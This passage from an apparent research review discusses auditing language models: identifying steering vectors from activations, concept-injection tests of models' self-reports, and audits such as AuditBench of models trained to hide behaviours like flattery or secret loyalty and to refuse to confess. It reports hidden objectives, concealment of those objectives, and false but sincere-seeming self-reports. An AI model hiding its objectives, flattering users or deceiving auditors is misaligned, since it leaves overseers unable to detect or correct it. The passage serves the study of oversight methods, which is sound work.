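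The simpler of the two methods compares the activations with each vector by cosine similarity and picks the closer match. The other trains a small neural network on activations from texts with known sources. Both classify each token separately and then take a majority vote over the text. The table shows the percentage of correct attributions for news articles, where guessing would get 50 percent.

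| Method | Original text | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, one token | 62.9 | 58.6 |
| Cosine similarity, whole text | 84.6 | 77.8 |
| Trained network, one token | 90.5 | 80.0 |
| Trained network, whole text | 99.1 | 89.3 |

A direction added at a middle layer can thus reappear when the model reads the sampled text. Ardoin and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the steering in the text itself. The trait scores Venkatesh and Kurapath used could have missed such a trace.

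The method identifies a vector from a list of known candidates and can't reconstruct an unknown one. Accuracy fell as Ardoin and colleagues added more candidates, and it fell to chance when a model with a different architecture had written the text. They tested random vectors rather than personas, but the same design could test personas. The auditor would generate replies under several candidate system prompts, feed the replies back through the model and train the classifier on the activations. The auditor should also train a second classifier on the words alone, since a persona may change the vocabulary enough to be identified without the activations.

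### Asking a model about its own state

Asking the model what state it is in would be much simpler, but its answer may be correct just because it learned that answer in training, as it can with its own name.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out stricter criteria for a model's report of its own internal state. The report must be accurate and must change if the state changes. The model must not have inferred the answer from its own earlier output. The report should also reflect some internal recognition of the state, not just an impulse to say a particular word. Lindsey tested this last criterion only indirectly.

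In 2025, Lindsey used a form of steering called concept injection to create states with known contents. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the vector to the activations while asking whether the model detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the reply reported an injection before mentioning the word and identified the concept correctly.

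At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors didn't increase the rate of "Yes" on unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "Yes" can't explain the result. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the injection.

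*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on open models. The table shows how often three versions of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection, whether or not they named the right concept.

| Version | With an injection | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before chat training | 39.5 to 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat model without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

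The base model reported injections just as often when there were none, so its reports contained no useful information. The chat model's reports were much better evidence, but it missed most injections. Removing the direction associated with refusals made it report far more injections, which suggests that training had taught it to deny having internal states. A denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

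*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that a Qwen and a Llama model could often detect that a concept had been injected but then named the wrong one. The Qwen model gave no false alarms in 30 trials and the Llama model gave none in 50. With so few trials, their actual false alarm rates could still be as high as about 10 and 6 percent, respectively.

False alarms matter most when unusual states are rare. Suppose a model answers "Yes" when asked about an injection in 20 percent of altered runs and 3 percent of normal ones. Three percent is about the highest false-alarm rate consistent with seeing none in 100 trials. If half of all runs are altered, a "Yes" raises the probability of an injection from 50 to 87 percent. If only one run in 100 is altered, it raises the probability from 1 to about 6 percent. A "No" changes the probability little in either case, lowering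 it from 50 to 45 percent in the first.

Gemma reported injected vectors most reliably when it answered as its usual assistant. When the prompt presented the exchange as a story or as a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob, it also reported injections that hadn't happened. A persona could similarly affect the accuracy of a model's reports about that persona. A system prompt also differs from an injected vector because the model can read it in its context.

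Manipulating a model's internal state can also make it give a false report that looks sincere. Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident, but when Lindsey also injected a vector for bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted it as intentional. This answer depended on the earlier activations, but it was false because Lindsey had written the word.

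A model's self-report needs an independent check. On an open model, a researcher can measure the activations, or change them and ask the model again. On a closed model, an outsider can only compare the report with other behaviour, such as decisions that would differ between the personas the model might have adopted.

### Auditing with and without access to internals

Audits for hidden behaviour test whether access to internals helps in practice. In 2025, Marks et al. trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed. This result doesn't show how much the activations helped, because only one team lacked access to them and that team also lacked the training data.

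Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*, using AI agents as the auditors. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

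The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. The table shows how its success rate changed with some of the extra tools. For the helper tools, a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results to the agent.

| Extra tool | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text without chat formatting, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
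| Generating the user's next message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the three black-box tools did no better than ordinary chat, so most of the benefit came from trying many different prompts. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations.

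These results don't show that activations contain less information than text. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent could fail to use the evidence a tool revealed, or fail to separate it from noise. A more capable agent or a human expert might learn more from the same activations.

Not every API user can expect a success rate of 58 percent. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) classifies a method as black-box if it only supplies tokens and samples more, but notes that some of these methods need more than a standard API, such as the ability to have the model complete a user's message. A customer with an ordinary chat window can't do this, and also can't set the system prompt, which the agent could.

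The black-box tools worked best on models trained on documents. For models trained on example conversations, the improvement was small, and it largely disappeared when Sheshadri and colleagues used their stronger method of training models not to confess.
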